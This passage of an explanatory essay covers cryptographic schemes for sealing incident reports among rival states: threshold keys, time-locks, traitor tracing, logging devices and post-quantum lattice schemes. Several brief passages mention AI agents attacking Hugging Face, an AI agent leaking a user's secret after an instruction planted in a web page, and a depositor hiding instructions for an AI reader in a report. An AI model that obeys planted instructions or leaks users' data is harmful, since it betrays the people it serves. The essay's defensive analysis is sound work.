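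In practice, B might not have to wait, because nothing in a share prevents its early use. The simplest way to build a falling threshold is to make three joint keys, with thresholds of five, four and three, and seal a copy of each report key with each of them. B's bloc would then hold three shares of the weakest key from the first day and could use them in private.

A timekeeper could prevent that. The seven holders would use a threshold of five, and the timekeeper, a separate institution, would keep two extra shares. Twelve hours into an emergency, it would use one extra share to publish a partial decryption of the report, so that any four holders could complete the decryption. After 24 hours it would do the same with the other share. It would have to publish partial decryptions rather than the shares themselves, because releasing a share would weaken the protection of every report sealed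 with the same key. But B's bloc and the timekeeper would together hold five shares from the start, so A would have to trust the timekeeper as much as N.

The lowest threshold must therefore be larger than the largest bloc. With blocs of three, the threshold can fall only from five to four. A's veto then becomes a 12-hour delay, after which B needs N. A could use the delay to publish the report itself or to show N that the request is unfounded. But a scheme that starts at four is 12 hours faster for the water company.

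### Locks that open by themselves

All of these remedies still rely on somebody to consent. Cryptographers have also built locks that open with time, without anyone's decision.

Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, described a calculation that nobody can finish early by using more computers. A small version can hide the report key 30 from the earlier examples:

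1. The author picks two secret prime numbers, 23 and 47, and publishes their product, 1081.
2. To solve the puzzle, a computer starts with 2 and squares the result ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 1081. It gets 4, 16, 256, 676, 794, 213, 1048, 8, 64 and finally 853.
3. The author has a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, which is 1024. Anyone who knows the two primes can replace that exponent with its remainder after division by 22 × 46, or 1012. The remainder is 12, and 2¹² is 4096, which leaves 853.
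4. The author adds the report key to 853 and publishes the sum, 883. Whoever has done the squarings can subtract 853 and get 30.

A real puzzle uses primes with hundreds of digits, so others can't find the shortcut, and it may require trillions of squarings. Each squaring uses the result of the one before, so a thousand computers are no faster than one, though a faster computer does help.

In April 1999 Rivest published a puzzle of about 80 trillion squarings, meant to last 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved it on 15 April 2019. He had used an ordinary desktop processor for three years and three months, according to Rivest's *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (2019). A team with specialised hardware finished on 10 May after two months of computing, about twenty times as fast. Rivest told MIT CSAIL, in *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*,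 that the resources needed for a single squaring had fallen much more than expected.

An error of 15 years would be bad enough for a sealed report, but a puzzle's delay also starts at the wrong time. It starts when somebody begins to compute, and anyone with a copy can begin on the day of the deposit. If A had attached a two-day puzzle to its report of 12 May, B could have read the report on 14 May, before the emergency. With a ten-year puzzle, B could not have read it on 21 May. No length is right, because the author has to choose it before knowing when the emergency will come.

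Rivest and colleagues thought their puzzles were best suited to delays of less than a month and preferred trusted agents where timing had to be exact. In one version, each agent would publish a public key for every future day and release the matching private key on that day. They calculated that fifty years of daily keys would take about 3.6 megabytes.

In *tlock*, Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler showed how to do this without a list of keys. Their method uses a public *randomness beacon*, a service that publishes an unpredictable number at fixed intervals. The League of Entropy, a group of companies, universities and foundations, runs one with software called drand. Each published value is a digital signature on the current round number, which enough members must produce together using their shares of a joint key. Anyone can encrypt a message using the network's public key and a future round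 number, and the signature for that round decrypts it. The beacon's operators do no extra work and needn't know that the message exists. The author can't prevent the message from being opened once the round arrives.

The timing is much more precise than a puzzle's. The network that drand (2023) announced as "quicknet" publishes every three seconds. But the lock depends on the operators as well as the mathematics. Enough of them acting together could sign a future round today and read everything locked to it. They can also close the service. The League launched fastnet, an earlier network with time-lock support, in March 2023 and had announced plans to retire it by July. In *fastnet sunsetting dates are set*, drand told users to move to quicknet by 31 October. A report locked to a later fastnet round would stay shut unless the operators produced the missing signature.

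The author still chooses the opening date when sealing the message. Gailly and colleagues suggest an inheritance scheme in which an owner locks the key to digital money until a future date and moves the money elsewhere if the transfer turns out to be unnecessary. A depositor can't do the same with a report, because the rival already has a copy and the secrets in it can't be moved.

Time-lock encryption could still help after an emergency has begun. At 06:30 on 21 May, N could compute its partial decryption for the second layer, lock it to the beacon's round for noon, and publish it with a proof that it is genuine. A would have until noon to cooperate or to warn anyone the report might endanger. Neither government would gain anything by threatening N in the meantime, because N could no longer stop the release. However, N also could not stop it if A proved at 09:00 that the request was a trick,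 and the method works only if N is awake at 06:30 to set it up.

### The morning of 21 May, hour by hour

The timetable below assumes a threshold of four, one neutral, and a reserve with its own share. The durations are estimates for well-rehearsed holders. B calls A's company when sending the request. The last column shows what could happen if the company cooperates.

| Time | The holders | The depositor |
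|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | B sends the request and its evidence to all holders | The company's duty engineer answers the telephone |
| 06:15 | Every duty officer except N's confirms receipt | The engineer finds the stolen login in the company's copy of the report |
| 06:30 | N misses the deadline, and R starts trying other ways to reach it | The company sends B the full list of accounts |
| 07:00 | A's holders send a signed no | B has disabled every account on the list |
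| 07:30 | R gives up on N and takes over | The company releases the key to the second layer, and B checks the list against the deposit |
| 08:30 | R's staff put the chance of a connection above the agreed figure, and R consents | |
| 09:30 | B's holders and R have each brought two officials to a safe and computed a partial decryption | |
| 09:35 | The collector combines the four values and sends B the list | |
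| 10:05 | B has disabled every account on the list | |

The holders need about three and a half hours to give B a list that the company could send in thirty minutes. That is quick by treaty standards. The test-ban rules allow two hours to acknowledge a request for an inspection and six to pass it to the accused state.

An automated intruder can do a lot in three hours. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July took about 17,000 actions. Spread evenly over two days, that would be about 180 in the company's half hour and about 1,270 before the holders delivered the list.

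The timetable also assumes that R consents. If N had sent a signed refusal at 06:10, R would not have been allowed to take part, and B would have received nothing from the holders all day. If *k* were five, A's refusal at 07:00 would have prevented decryption.

A depositor can give a direct warning without anyone's consent, but only if it knows it is responsible and is willing to say so. OpenAI took five days to do so in July. A's company left the stolen login out of its warning in May. A rule requiring the open warning to list every stolen credential would have placed little burden on the company, and B wouldn't have needed the second layer.

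B should contact the company and the holders at the same time, because it can't know which of them will fail. If the company sends the list at 06:30 and B can check it against the deposit, B can withdraw its request to the holders before any official has opened a safe. If the company has gone bankrupt, or its lawyers have told the engineer not to answer the phone, the holders will have started work at 06:00 rather than after an hour of unanswered calls.

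## How an opening is carried out and how a secret one is detected

In the timetable for 21 May, a collector combined the holders' values and so saw the list of accounts before State B did. The holders can avoid this by letting the intended reader combine the values. An opening of the second layer could then go like this:

1. B signs a request. It gives the fingerprint of the 12 May report, the layer B wants, the trigger, and the names and public keys of the readers. B enters the request in the log and gets a receipt.
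2. Each holder checks the signature, the receipt and the readers' names, and compares the fingerprint with its own copy of the deposit. It also checks the depositor's proof, which would expose an altered copy.
3. Each consenting holder computes its partial decryption and attaches the usual proof. It encrypts both with the reader's public key and signs the result.
4. The reader decrypts the four values, checks the proofs, combines the values into the layer's key and opens the text.
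5. The reader signs a record with the time, the text's fingerprint and the name of everyone who saw it, and adds this to the log.

The encryption in step 3 matters because every holder has a copy of the deposit. If the holders published their partial decryptions, anyone with a copy could read the layer.

*CALYPSO* (Kokoris-Kogias, Alp and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar system for sharing documents. A document's author names a permitted reader, the reader posts a request on a public ledger, and a committee with key shares releases the document to that reader alone. A read request took about 10 seconds with four committee members and 150 seconds with 256, so computing time would add little to the hour officials need to reach their safes.

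Simpler designs than CALYPSO allow an outsider to resubmit somebody else's sealed document with itself listed as the reader. The depositor's proof prevents this if the header lists who may read the report. The header should list institutions rather than people, since a company can't know which engineer will be on duty in an emergency a year later.

### Readers and their copies

B's engineers have to see the list of accounts to disable them, but they don't need to know what A's unreleased model can do. For the bottom layer, B might accept an answer from N's specialists to one question, such as whether anyone had instructed the model to attack B.

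The reader could also be a program. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a user's data inside protected hardware and releases nothing until a log has recorded the exact contents, the recipient and the reason. In the paper's example, an AI agent leaks a user's secret. A second agent investigates inside the hardware, and the service provider gets a diagnosis without seeing the secret. Recording each disclosure slowed tasks by about 0.4%.

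An AI program could read A's bottom layer in the same way and release a one-page answer that both states can inspect. Both states would have to trust the chip maker. A also wrote the text that the program reads, so it could hide instructions there. The leak in Shiina and colleagues' example began with an instruction planted in a web page.

Once a person has read a report, cryptography can't limit what they do with it. A reading room without telephones makes copying harder. The holders could also give each reader a slightly different version so they could trace a leaked page to its source, though two readers who compared versions could find the differences. Neither measure works for the list of accounts, which B's engineers will paste into their own systems within minutes. Opening fewer layers is a more dependable safeguard.

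### Opening a report in private

As a teenager, Mark Ryan left his parents a sealed envelope when he went out in the evening. If he didn't come home, they could open it and tell the police where he had gone. If he did, he took it back and could see that nobody had opened it. *Making Decryption Accountable* (Ryan, 2017) uses this story to show that an encrypted file doesn't reveal whether it has been opened, because someone who has the file and its key can decrypt it without changing it.

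The same is true of any *k* holders. Suppose *k* is four and an official at N gives B one partial decryption. B combines it with its own three on a laptop, which changes neither the copies in the other archives nor the log. N's partial decryption for one layer might be a few dozen bytes, short enough for a text message. If the official hands over N's key share instead, B can open all the other reports too.

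A might still learn of a secret opening from B's behaviour. A's company could include in the report a decoy account that it mentions nowhere else, and watch for login attempts. An attempt would suggest that somebody had read the report, but wouldn't show who had opened it. The seven holders can form 35 groups of four, and the only group without any of A's holders is B's three plus N. A would therefore suspect N at once. A could be wrong, because a thief might have stolen N's share or bribed somebody at A's laboratory.

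### Tracing the holders who sold a key

*Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem) starts from the problem that holders can sell access at no risk to themselves. In the paper's model, at least *k* holders build and sell a decoder, a program that opens any message sealed with the joint key. A whistleblower then gives investigators a copy of the decoder.

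Finding a holder's share inside the decoder would prove nothing in an ordinary threshold scheme, because any *k* holders can calculate everyone else's share. In the toy key with five holders and a threshold of three, holders 1, 3 and 5 have the shares 8, 10 and 11. Using the weights 11, 5 and 2, they get 11 × 8 + 5 × 10 + 2 × 11 = 160. The remainder after dividing by 17 is 7, which is holder 2's share. The three could put it in the decoder to frame holder 2.

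Traceable schemes therefore use a different kind of key share, and investigators feed the decoder test messages without looking inside it. In one simplified version, each test message makes one more holder's share useless:

1. The first message can't be opened with A1's share, the next excludes A1 and A2, and the third excludes all of A's holders. A decoder built from the shares of N and B's three holders opens all three messages.
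2. The fourth message excludes N's share as well. The decoder now has only three useful shares and fails.
3. A decoder without N's share couldn't have told the third message from the fourth, so it would have treated them alike. The difference shows that N took part.

If B1 had come first in the order, the decoder would have failed at B1, and the later messages would have revealed nothing about N. Finding one culprit is therefore much easier than finding them all. This is a serious limitation when the buyer already holds a share, as B does. *Threshold Traitor Tracing Revisited* (Bormet, Faust and Othman, 2026) shows that existing techniques are vulnerable to such insiders and proposes tracing several culprits at once.

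Boneh, Partap and Zhandry (2026) write in *Catching Many Traitors in Threshold Traitor Tracing* that all existing techniques for catching nearly all *k* culprits require encrypted messages that get longer as *k* grows. In one of their schemes, the length grows with the square of *k*. That would be a burden for a committee of hundreds but probably not for seven holders. Rivals would also need a scheme that lets anyone do the tracing. Canard, Papon and Phan (2025) point out in *Public Traceability in Threshold Decryption* that some of the original schemes leave tracing to one authority, and A and B would have to agree on that authority.

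Tracing works only if there is a decoder to test. Boneh, Partap and Rotem acknowledge that the culprits could instead run an anonymous decryption service and shut it down when they received a suspicious message. They expect many buyers to dislike this, because the sellers would see the decrypted text first, but B would hardly mind if N saw A's report. If B wants only one report, N can send a single number, which leaves no decoder to test. Tracing could therefore deter N from selling its key share, but it would do little to stop N from helping B open one report.

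### Devices that refuse unlogged requests

Ryan proposed locking the key inside a device that decrypts only what someone has already requested in a public log. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (Cheval, Moreira and Ryan, 2023) describes a version for several trustees, each with a key share. Each trustee's device needs to store only its keys and the last summary hash of the log it received.

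1. The requester enters the request in the log, which produces a new summary hash.
2. The requester gives the device two proofs. One shows that the request is in the log, and the other that the log still contains everything it contained when the device last saw it.
3. The device checks both proofs, computes its partial decryption and stores the new hash.

Cheval and colleagues used a program that checks security protocols to prove that if someone else learns a secret that an honest depositor encrypted, the depositor will find a decryption request for it in the log, provided the depositor can read and verify the log. This holds even if the log's operator is dishonest, but the trustees' devices must behave correctly.

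An operator could still give the device a private copy of the log. To detect this, the depositor sends the device a fresh random number. The device signs it together with the last hash it received, and the depositor compares that hash with the public log. A depositor who gets no answer, or can't read the log, should assume that somebody has opened the report. By that rule, if the storm of 20 May had cut N's cable, A would have had to treat the damage as a secret opening.

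B keeps its own three devices in its buildings and can take them apart, but it still needs a fourth partial decryption. If N's device works properly, N's official can't supply one without leaving an entry in the log. In the earlier example, B had an 18.5% chance of stealing one of the four shares it lacked. If a thief must also defeat the device that holds the share, and manages this 5% of the time, B's chance of an unlogged opening falls to about 1%.

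Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and Mazières (2020) built *SafetyPin*, a related system for phone backups, from 100 hardware modules that cost about $20 each. A module returns its part of a backup key only after checking that the recovery attempt is in a log that outsiders can watch. For a full service with 3,100 modules, the researchers estimated that each recovery would involve 40 modules and take about a second. Attackers who controlled one module in sixteen still couldn't read a backup, largely because they wouldn't know which 40 to attack. A scheme between states would lack that protection, because everyone would know the seven holders.

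Someone also has to make the devices, and Ryan suggested an international coalition of companies that want to protect their reputations. Neither state is likely to rely on reputation alone, because the Swiss firm Crypto AG secretly belonged to two intelligence services. Each state could pick several devices at random from a batch and take them apart before the holders installed the rest.

### Scafuro's break-glass encryption

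Cryptographers have also tried to make the encrypted file itself show that someone opened it. Scafuro (2019), in *Break-glass Encryption*, considers a user who stores encrypted files with a cloud company and may lose her key. The scheme should have five properties:

- **Completeness:** if both sides follow the procedure, the user can recover her files without the key.
- **Confidentiality:** if nobody breaks the glass, the company learns nothing about the files.
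- **Break-glass confidentiality:** if the user asks for a break, the company still learns nothing.
- **Detectability:** if the company breaks the glass without permission, it can decrypt each file exactly once, and the user detects every violation unless the company refuses to respond.
- **Accountability:** the user can prove an improper break to others.

The user gives the company a tamper-resistant token that contains her key. The token accepts only requests that the company has signed. It decrypts one file, encrypts the result for whoever asked, and produces a new version of the file marked as broken. The new version includes the signed request, which gives the user proof that the company approved the opening. The company could try to hide the mark by returning an old version, so each file also contains a date, and the token renews all the files at regular intervals. The user can then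 detect an old version by its out-of-date file.

A user who has lost her key can't sign a request for help, so the company sends an alert to an address she registered earlier and waits. She can object if she still has her secrets. If nobody answers, the silence counts as permission, and the company needs evidence of the silence that others can check, such as a stretch of a public blockchain with no reply in it.

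Scafuro calls the construction impractical and presents it to show that such a scheme is possible. The construction also depends on a single company keeping a single token. Scafuro rejects giving the key to a group of people instead, because they could agree to decrypt a file without the user noticing. Sealed reports use this group arrangement. Each of the seven holders has its own copy, and a mark on N's copy doesn't appear on B's. Putting every key share in a token would help, but the holders would still need a shared record of what each token had done. Cheval and colleagues use a log for this.

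B's incentives also differ from a cloud company's. A cloud company that cheats one customer may lose the others, but B has no customers to lose and may want only a single reading. B could also cut A's connection and then present A's silence as consent.

### Accountable secret warrants

The holders may not want the public to know that an emergency is under way, and courts that approve secret surveillance have a similar problem. In 2016 Google received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement agencies for data on 57,392 accounts. Frankle, Park and colleagues explain in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018) that courts often seal the orders behind such requests and then forget to unseal them.

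In the design by Frankle and colleagues, a judge posts a commitment to each order on a public ledger, with the date the seal expires. The investigators post a commitment to their request for data, with a zero-knowledge proof that it matches an order. The company does the same for the data it hands over. The courts can compute totals together without revealing individual cases. Frankle and colleagues mention a Brooklyn prosecutor who forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Under their system, the forged orders would have had no matching commitments from a judge.

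Holders could likewise post a commitment to B's request and prove that it met the agreed trigger, then reveal the request a month later. The trigger rules could also stay confidential. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) describes records that nobody can backdate and that let the public check whether officials obeyed a rule without learning the rule. Such records would suit an agreement whose exact thresholds are in a secret annex.

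Somebody still has to compare the records with real events. *Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors* (2021) proposes an oversight board in each jurisdiction that checks that every log entry matches a genuine warrant for a named suspect. This catches improper requests that were logged, but not investigators and a company who agree to log nothing. Frankle and colleagues concede that their system can't catch such an agreement either, and they rely on the trial judge to ask whether the parties logged the evidence properly.

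B may never need to show a court what it read. The agreement could say that neither state may cite a sealed report against the other unless the log records its opening. B then couldn't use a secret reading in a public accusation, but could still use it as intelligence.

### The Bybit theft

Honest holders can also be tricked into opening the wrong report. On 21 February 2025, staff at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, approved what looked like a routine transfer from its offline wallet. Their approval gave thieves control of the wallet, and the thieves took 401,347 ether. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* puts the loss at $1.46 billion. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea.

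*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs how thieves obtained the three or more signatures that Bybit's wallet required. Bybit approved transfers through a web page run by another company, Safe{Wallet}. The attackers altered the page's code through a developer's compromised machine.

1. The page worked normally until one of Bybit's signers was about to approve a transfer from the offline wallet.
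2. It then replaced the transfer with another instruction and sent that to the signer's device for signature.
3. After the signature, it put the original details back.
4. The signed instruction called a function named "transfer" that moved no money. It replaced the program controlling the wallet with the attackers' own, and they emptied the wallet.

Rivas and colleagues infer that the page showed the signers the transfer they expected. The signers' own devices would have received the false instruction, but much of it was a string of characters that few people can read. Bybit had also approved a genuine transfer of a similar form in January. Requiring three signatures gave little protection because all the signers trusted the same page.

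Somebody who controlled the software could use the same trick during the holders' monthly test with a dummy report. They could display "monthly test" and send the holders' devices the sealed key from A's 12 May report. Four honest holders would then open it, believing it was a drill.

The header offers a defence because the depositor's proof ties it to the sealed key. The device that holds the share can check the proof, read the header itself and display "State A, 12 May, second layer" on its own screen. The official should compare this with the signed request, and the fingerprint with the holder's own list of deposits. Rivas and colleagues recommend similar measures for wallets, including simpler, single-purpose software and a separate service that checks each transaction against fixed rules. If A, B and N each write their own programs, tampering with N's screen also won't deceive the other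 holders.

### After a proven secret opening

Suppose A accuses B and N of opening the 12 May report in secret, and shows that B has the text. That doesn't prove the accusation, because A's company has the text too and could have leaked it to discredit B. The agreement should require evidence that A couldn't have fabricated, such as a log entry that N's device signed, or a decoder that investigators have traced to N. Someone other than N would have to judge the evidence.

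If the accusation holds up, A should assume that B can read everything sealed with that joint key, unless the evidence shows that N gave away only a single partial decryption. The holders can replace N and create a new key, but this protects only future reports, because B keeps its old copies and whatever N gave it. A's company can change its passwords and rebuild its network, but B will still know what the unreleased model could do in May. If A's holders destroyed their old shares in protest, B and N could still read the sealed reports, and A would lose access to B's old ones.

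Some blockchain systems require members to deposit money that they lose if they cheat. To deter a secret opening, the penalty multiplied by the chance of proving it has to exceed the gain. If reading A's report is worth 10 to B and the chance of proof is 20%, the penalty has to be more than 50. If logging devices raise the chance to 80%, a penalty above 12.5 is enough.

Money may not matter much to a large state, so A might prefer the right to open a comparable report of B's. With a threshold of four, A's three holders could open it with the help of the reserve holder, R. With a threshold of five and N disqualified, they would also need one of B's own holders to help punish B.

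## Keeping sealed reports secret for decades

Suppose State A wants the bottom layer of its 12 May report to stay secret for thirty years. Most of the officials who guard the key shares today will have retired by then, and a spy who copies one share in the second year can wait for a chance to copy another. Alliances also change. In 1996 Finland and Sweden belonged to no military alliance, so either could have been the neutral holder between Russia and a NATO country. By 2024 both had joined NATO. Every holder also has a copy of the encrypted report, and can attack it with whatever computers and mathematics become available during the thirty years.

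The holders can do a good deal about stolen shares but much less about the copies.

### Changing the shares but not the key

In 1995 Amir Herzberg and three colleagues published the standard method for **proactive secret sharing**, in which the holders periodically replace all their shares with new ones for the same private key. Stolen shares then go out of date.

The toy key from the second section shows how. Five holders share the private key 13, with a threshold of three, and calculations keep only the remainder after division by 17.

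1. Each holder picks a random curve whose value at *x* = 0 is zero.
2. It sends every other holder the value of its curve at that holder's number, as in Pedersen's key ceremony.
3. Each holder adds up the values, including its own, and adds the total to its old share.
4. The holders test the new shares on a dummy report and then destroy the old ones.

| Holder | Curve it picks | Total of the values | Old share | New share |
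|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3x + 4x² | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 2 | 9x + 16x² | 14 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 12x + 2x² | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 7x + 11x² | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 8x + 2x² | 16 | 11 | 10 |

The new curves add nothing at zero, so the key is still 13. Holders 1, 3 and 5 can check this with their usual weights, since 4 × 14 + 3 × 0 + 11 × 10 = 166, which is 13 modulo 17. The public key also stays the same, so depositors don't have to do anything.

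Suppose a thief steals the old shares of holders 1 and 3, then steals holder 5's new share a year later. The same sum gives 4 × 8 + 3 × 10 + 11 × 10 = 172, which leaves a remainder of 2. Shares from different years can't be combined to recover the key, and the thief learns nothing about it from this mixture.

A saboteur could pick a curve that isn't zero at *x* = 0, which would change the key and make every report unreadable. Holders can detect this by checking that the first public number from Pedersen's ceremony is 64⁰, or 1. A thief who is still inside a holder's computer during the exchange also gets the new share, so holders should reinstall their computers' software first. NIST asks everyone who submits a threshold scheme to discuss "mobile" attackers, who corrupt one holder after another, but doesn't require a defence against them.

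The method also relies on holders destroying their old shares, and State B has no reason to destroy its own. If B's three holders keep every share they receive, B only has to steal the other shares it needs, all from any one year. The table assumes that each share has a 1% chance of being stolen each year for thirty years, but the 1% is an invented figure.

| Who wants the key | Shares to steal | Chance without new shares | Chance with new shares every year |
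|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider, *k* = 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 8% | 0.001% |
| B, *k* = 4 of 7 | 1 of 4 | 70% | 70% |
| B, *k* = 5 of 7 | 2 of 4 | 28% | 1.8% |
| B, *k* = 5 of 9, three neutrals | 2 of 6 | 49% | 4.3% |

Changing the shares doesn't help when B is only one share short of the threshold, because one share from any year is enough. This is a strong argument for setting the threshold at least two above the size of the largest bloc.

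### Replacing a holder

If N's government joins B's alliance, A will want another neutral to replace N. Yvo Desmedt and Sushil Jajodia described in 1997 how to hand a key to a new group without assembling it. Each old holder treats its own share as a secret and splits it among the new holders. Here holders 1, 3 and 5 pass the toy key to three new holders, X, Y and Z. The new threshold is two, so each old holder uses a straight line to split its share.

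| Old holder | Line it picks | Value for X | Value for Y | Value for Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (share 14) | 14 + 6x | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| 3 (share 0) | 2x | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 (share 10) | 10 + 3x | 13 | 16 | 2 |
| **New share** | | 8 | 3 | 15 |

Each new holder multiplies its three values by the old weights, 4, 3 and 11, and adds the results. X gets 12 + 6 + 143 = 161, which is 8 modulo 17. Any two new holders can now use the key. For X and Y, the weights are 2 and −1, so their values of 8 and 3 give the key, 2 × 8 − 3 = 13.

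The old shares still work, though. If N leaves with a copy of its share and B has kept its three old shares, together they can open every report sealed with that key. N should destroy its share before it leaves, and A will want to watch. If the share has always been inside a device that never reveals it, A's inspectors can at least see N's officials crush the device, but they can't rule out an earlier copy. If A doubts N, it should treat the departure like a secret opening and ask for a new joint key.

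A handover also needs *k* of the old holders, so a blocking group can prevent it. If *k* is five, B's three holders could keep a friendly N in place indefinitely.

### Quantum computers and copied deposits

New shares don't protect against an attacker who can compute the private key without them. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could quickly compute an ElGamal private key from the public key, even at realistic key sizes.

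Nobody has built one that large, but an attacker can copy encrypted data now and wait for one. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA says adversaries are already doing this. B wouldn't have to intercept anything, because A sends B's holders a copy of each report.

The US government wants its most important systems to use quantum-resistant key exchange by 2030 and the rest to do so by 2035. *NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration* (Johnson, 2026) reports that NIST now plans to retire the older methods faster. These deadlines suit systems that mostly protect new messages, but a report that must stay secret for thirty years needs quantum-resistant protection from the day its author seals it.

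### Threshold decryption with lattices

Most quantum-resistant encryption uses **lattices**, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In practice this means hiding a secret in equations that are all slightly wrong. A toy version can seal a single bit, a 0 or a 1, with remainders after division by 103:

1. The private key is 13. The public key contains pairs such as (20, 55) and (45, 71). The second number is 13 times the first, plus an error of 1.
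2. The depositor adds the two pairs to get (65, 23). To seal a 1, it also adds 51, about half of 103, which gives (65, 74). To seal a 0, it would add nothing.
3. The owner of the key computes 65 × 13, which leaves 21, and subtracts it from 74 to get 53. That is close to 51, so the bit is 1.

With one secret number, anyone could find the 13 by trying the few possible errors. Real systems have hundreds of secret numbers, and the errors then make the equations extremely hard to solve.

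Sharing this key is harder than sharing an ElGamal key. Suppose two holders have 4 and 9, which add up to 13. They compute 65 × 4, which leaves 54 after dividing by 103, and 65 × 9, which leaves 70. Together these give 21, the same as the full key. But anyone who sees the 54 can divide it by 65, modulo 103, and learn the first holder's share. So each holder first adds a small random error and sends, say, 56 and 67. Decryption then gives 54 instead of 53, which still means 1.

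With Shamir's shares, the weights multiply these errors. For holders 1, 3 and 5 the weights in this arithmetic are 92, 76 and 39, so an error of 1 from holder 1 becomes 92 and ruins the result. Designers have to use much larger numbers or split the key in a way that keeps the weights small. *Pilvi* (2025) lists problems with earlier designs: partial decryptions that grew with the number of holders, security proofs that covered only a weakened attacker, and numbers too large to be practical.

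The sizes have since become manageable. In *IND-CCA Lattice Threshold KEM under 30 KiB*, Boudgoust, Lapiha and colleagues (2026) reduced a sealed key from 540 kilobytes to just under 30. The new size is still hundreds of times larger than an ElGamal pair, but small compared with the logs in an incident report. They later found that a miscalculation had left their original settings short of the claimed security, and had to revise them.

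The remaining drawbacks matter more to rivals. In *Amber*, Lapiha (2026) compared two versions of a successor. One withstands an attacker who chooses which holders to compromise during the attack, but a holder can spoil a decryption by sending false values. The other tolerates false values but is proven secure only against an attacker who chooses those holders at the start. A scheme that must last thirty years among hostile governments needs both properties. Both versions also take three rounds of messages, so A's holders probably couldn't follow the suggestion in the section on refusals and leave a finished partial decryption with N in advance.

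The holders also can't simply split a key for ML-KEM, the NIST standard for sealing short keys. NIST calls a threshold version of a complete scheme like this "likely impractical" because the holders would have to jointly run hash functions on data that none of them may see. It asks designers to work on the encryption step inside ML-KEM instead.

NIST's call for threshold schemes had drawn sixty preliminary proposals by the end of its third round of talks on 13 October. Seven include public-key encryption. Amber and Adamas use lattices, THQC uses error-correcting codes, and Kea uses maps between elliptic curves. NIST originally wanted complete submissions by 19 October and a first report in about 2027. It then put off setting the deadline until after the talks, and in late November it still had not posted a date on its page.

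### The November 2026 lattice results

Most practical lattice systems save space by building their equations from a repeating pattern, which cryptographers have long worried might also help an attacker. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) argued in June that *ideal lattices*, a heavily patterned kind, were already so damaged that no expert would recommend relying on them.

At the end of November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern in *module lattices*, which ML-KEM uses. Anthropic had shown the work two weeks earlier to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the algorithm runs in *quasi-polynomial* time, roughly *n* to the power of log *n*, where *n* is the size of each patterned block.

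If the time were exactly that, with logarithms to base 2, attacking a block of size 256 would take 2⁶⁴ steps and attacking one of size 1,024 would take 2¹⁰⁰. An attack that takes 2ⁿ steps would need 2²⁵⁶ and 2¹⁰²⁴ steps for the same sizes. So making the blocks larger would add much less security than cryptographers had thought.

The formula, however, leaves out enormous constant factors. CIRG found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of ML-KEM, or of ML-DSA, the matching standard for signatures. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are still infeasible. The standards also keep *n* at 256 and increase security by adding blocks, which the algorithm handles less well. CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will threaten the standards.

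Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without the pattern, and some of its other results strengthen the case for those lattices.

On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its standards, and it urged organisations to adopt the standards faster. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Keegan Ryan (2026) told engineers already using ML-KEM to do nothing for now, because they could easily make a mistake if they changed keys in a hurry.

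That is sensible advice for a website, which can switch methods if the attack improves, but the method used to seal a thirty-year report can't be changed later. Newer methods have a poor record over much shorter periods. Dustin Moody, who leads NIST's work on them, told Johnson that every round of evaluation had removed at least one algorithm because of newly discovered flaws. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, then still a candidate, in about an hour on one processor core. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a quantum-resistant signature scheme.

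ML-KEM has had far more scrutiny than SIKE or HAWK. But Anthropic said its new results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", which ML-KEM uses. *Amber* (Boudgoust, del Pino and colleagues, 2026) also bases its threshold scheme on structured lattices. A depositor who needs secrecy until the 2050s shouldn't rely on such a scheme alone.

### Two unrelated layers of encryption

CIRG recommends combining encryption methods that rest on different mathematics. The depositor could split the report key, 30, into 88 and 45, whose sum of 133 leaves a remainder of 30 when divided by 103. It would seal the 88 with a lattice scheme and the 45 with a scheme based on error-correcting codes. An attacker who broke only one scheme would learn nothing about the key.

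The obvious code-based choice is HQC, which NIST picked as a backup for ML-KEM. SecurityWeek's *NIST Announces HQC as Fifth Standardized Post Quantum Algorithm* gave 2027 as the expected date for the final standard, and Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* reported on 4 December 2026 that the standard was still unfinished. Threshold decryption for HQC is even newer. Giorgi, Laguillaumie and colleagues (2026) present their protocol in *Constant-Round Secure Distributed Decoding and HQC Threshold Decryption* as the first designed for this purpose.

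The depositor could also seal a third part with ElGamal, in case both newer methods have flaws that an ordinary computer can exploit. Each layer requires another key ceremony and another share for every holder to look after. If any layer fails to decrypt, nobody can read the report.

### Sharing the report without a public key

Shamir's method can split the report itself instead of a key. The depositor treats the text as a series of numbers and gives each holder one share of every number. As with a shared key, fewer than *k* shares reveal nothing, however powerful computers become.

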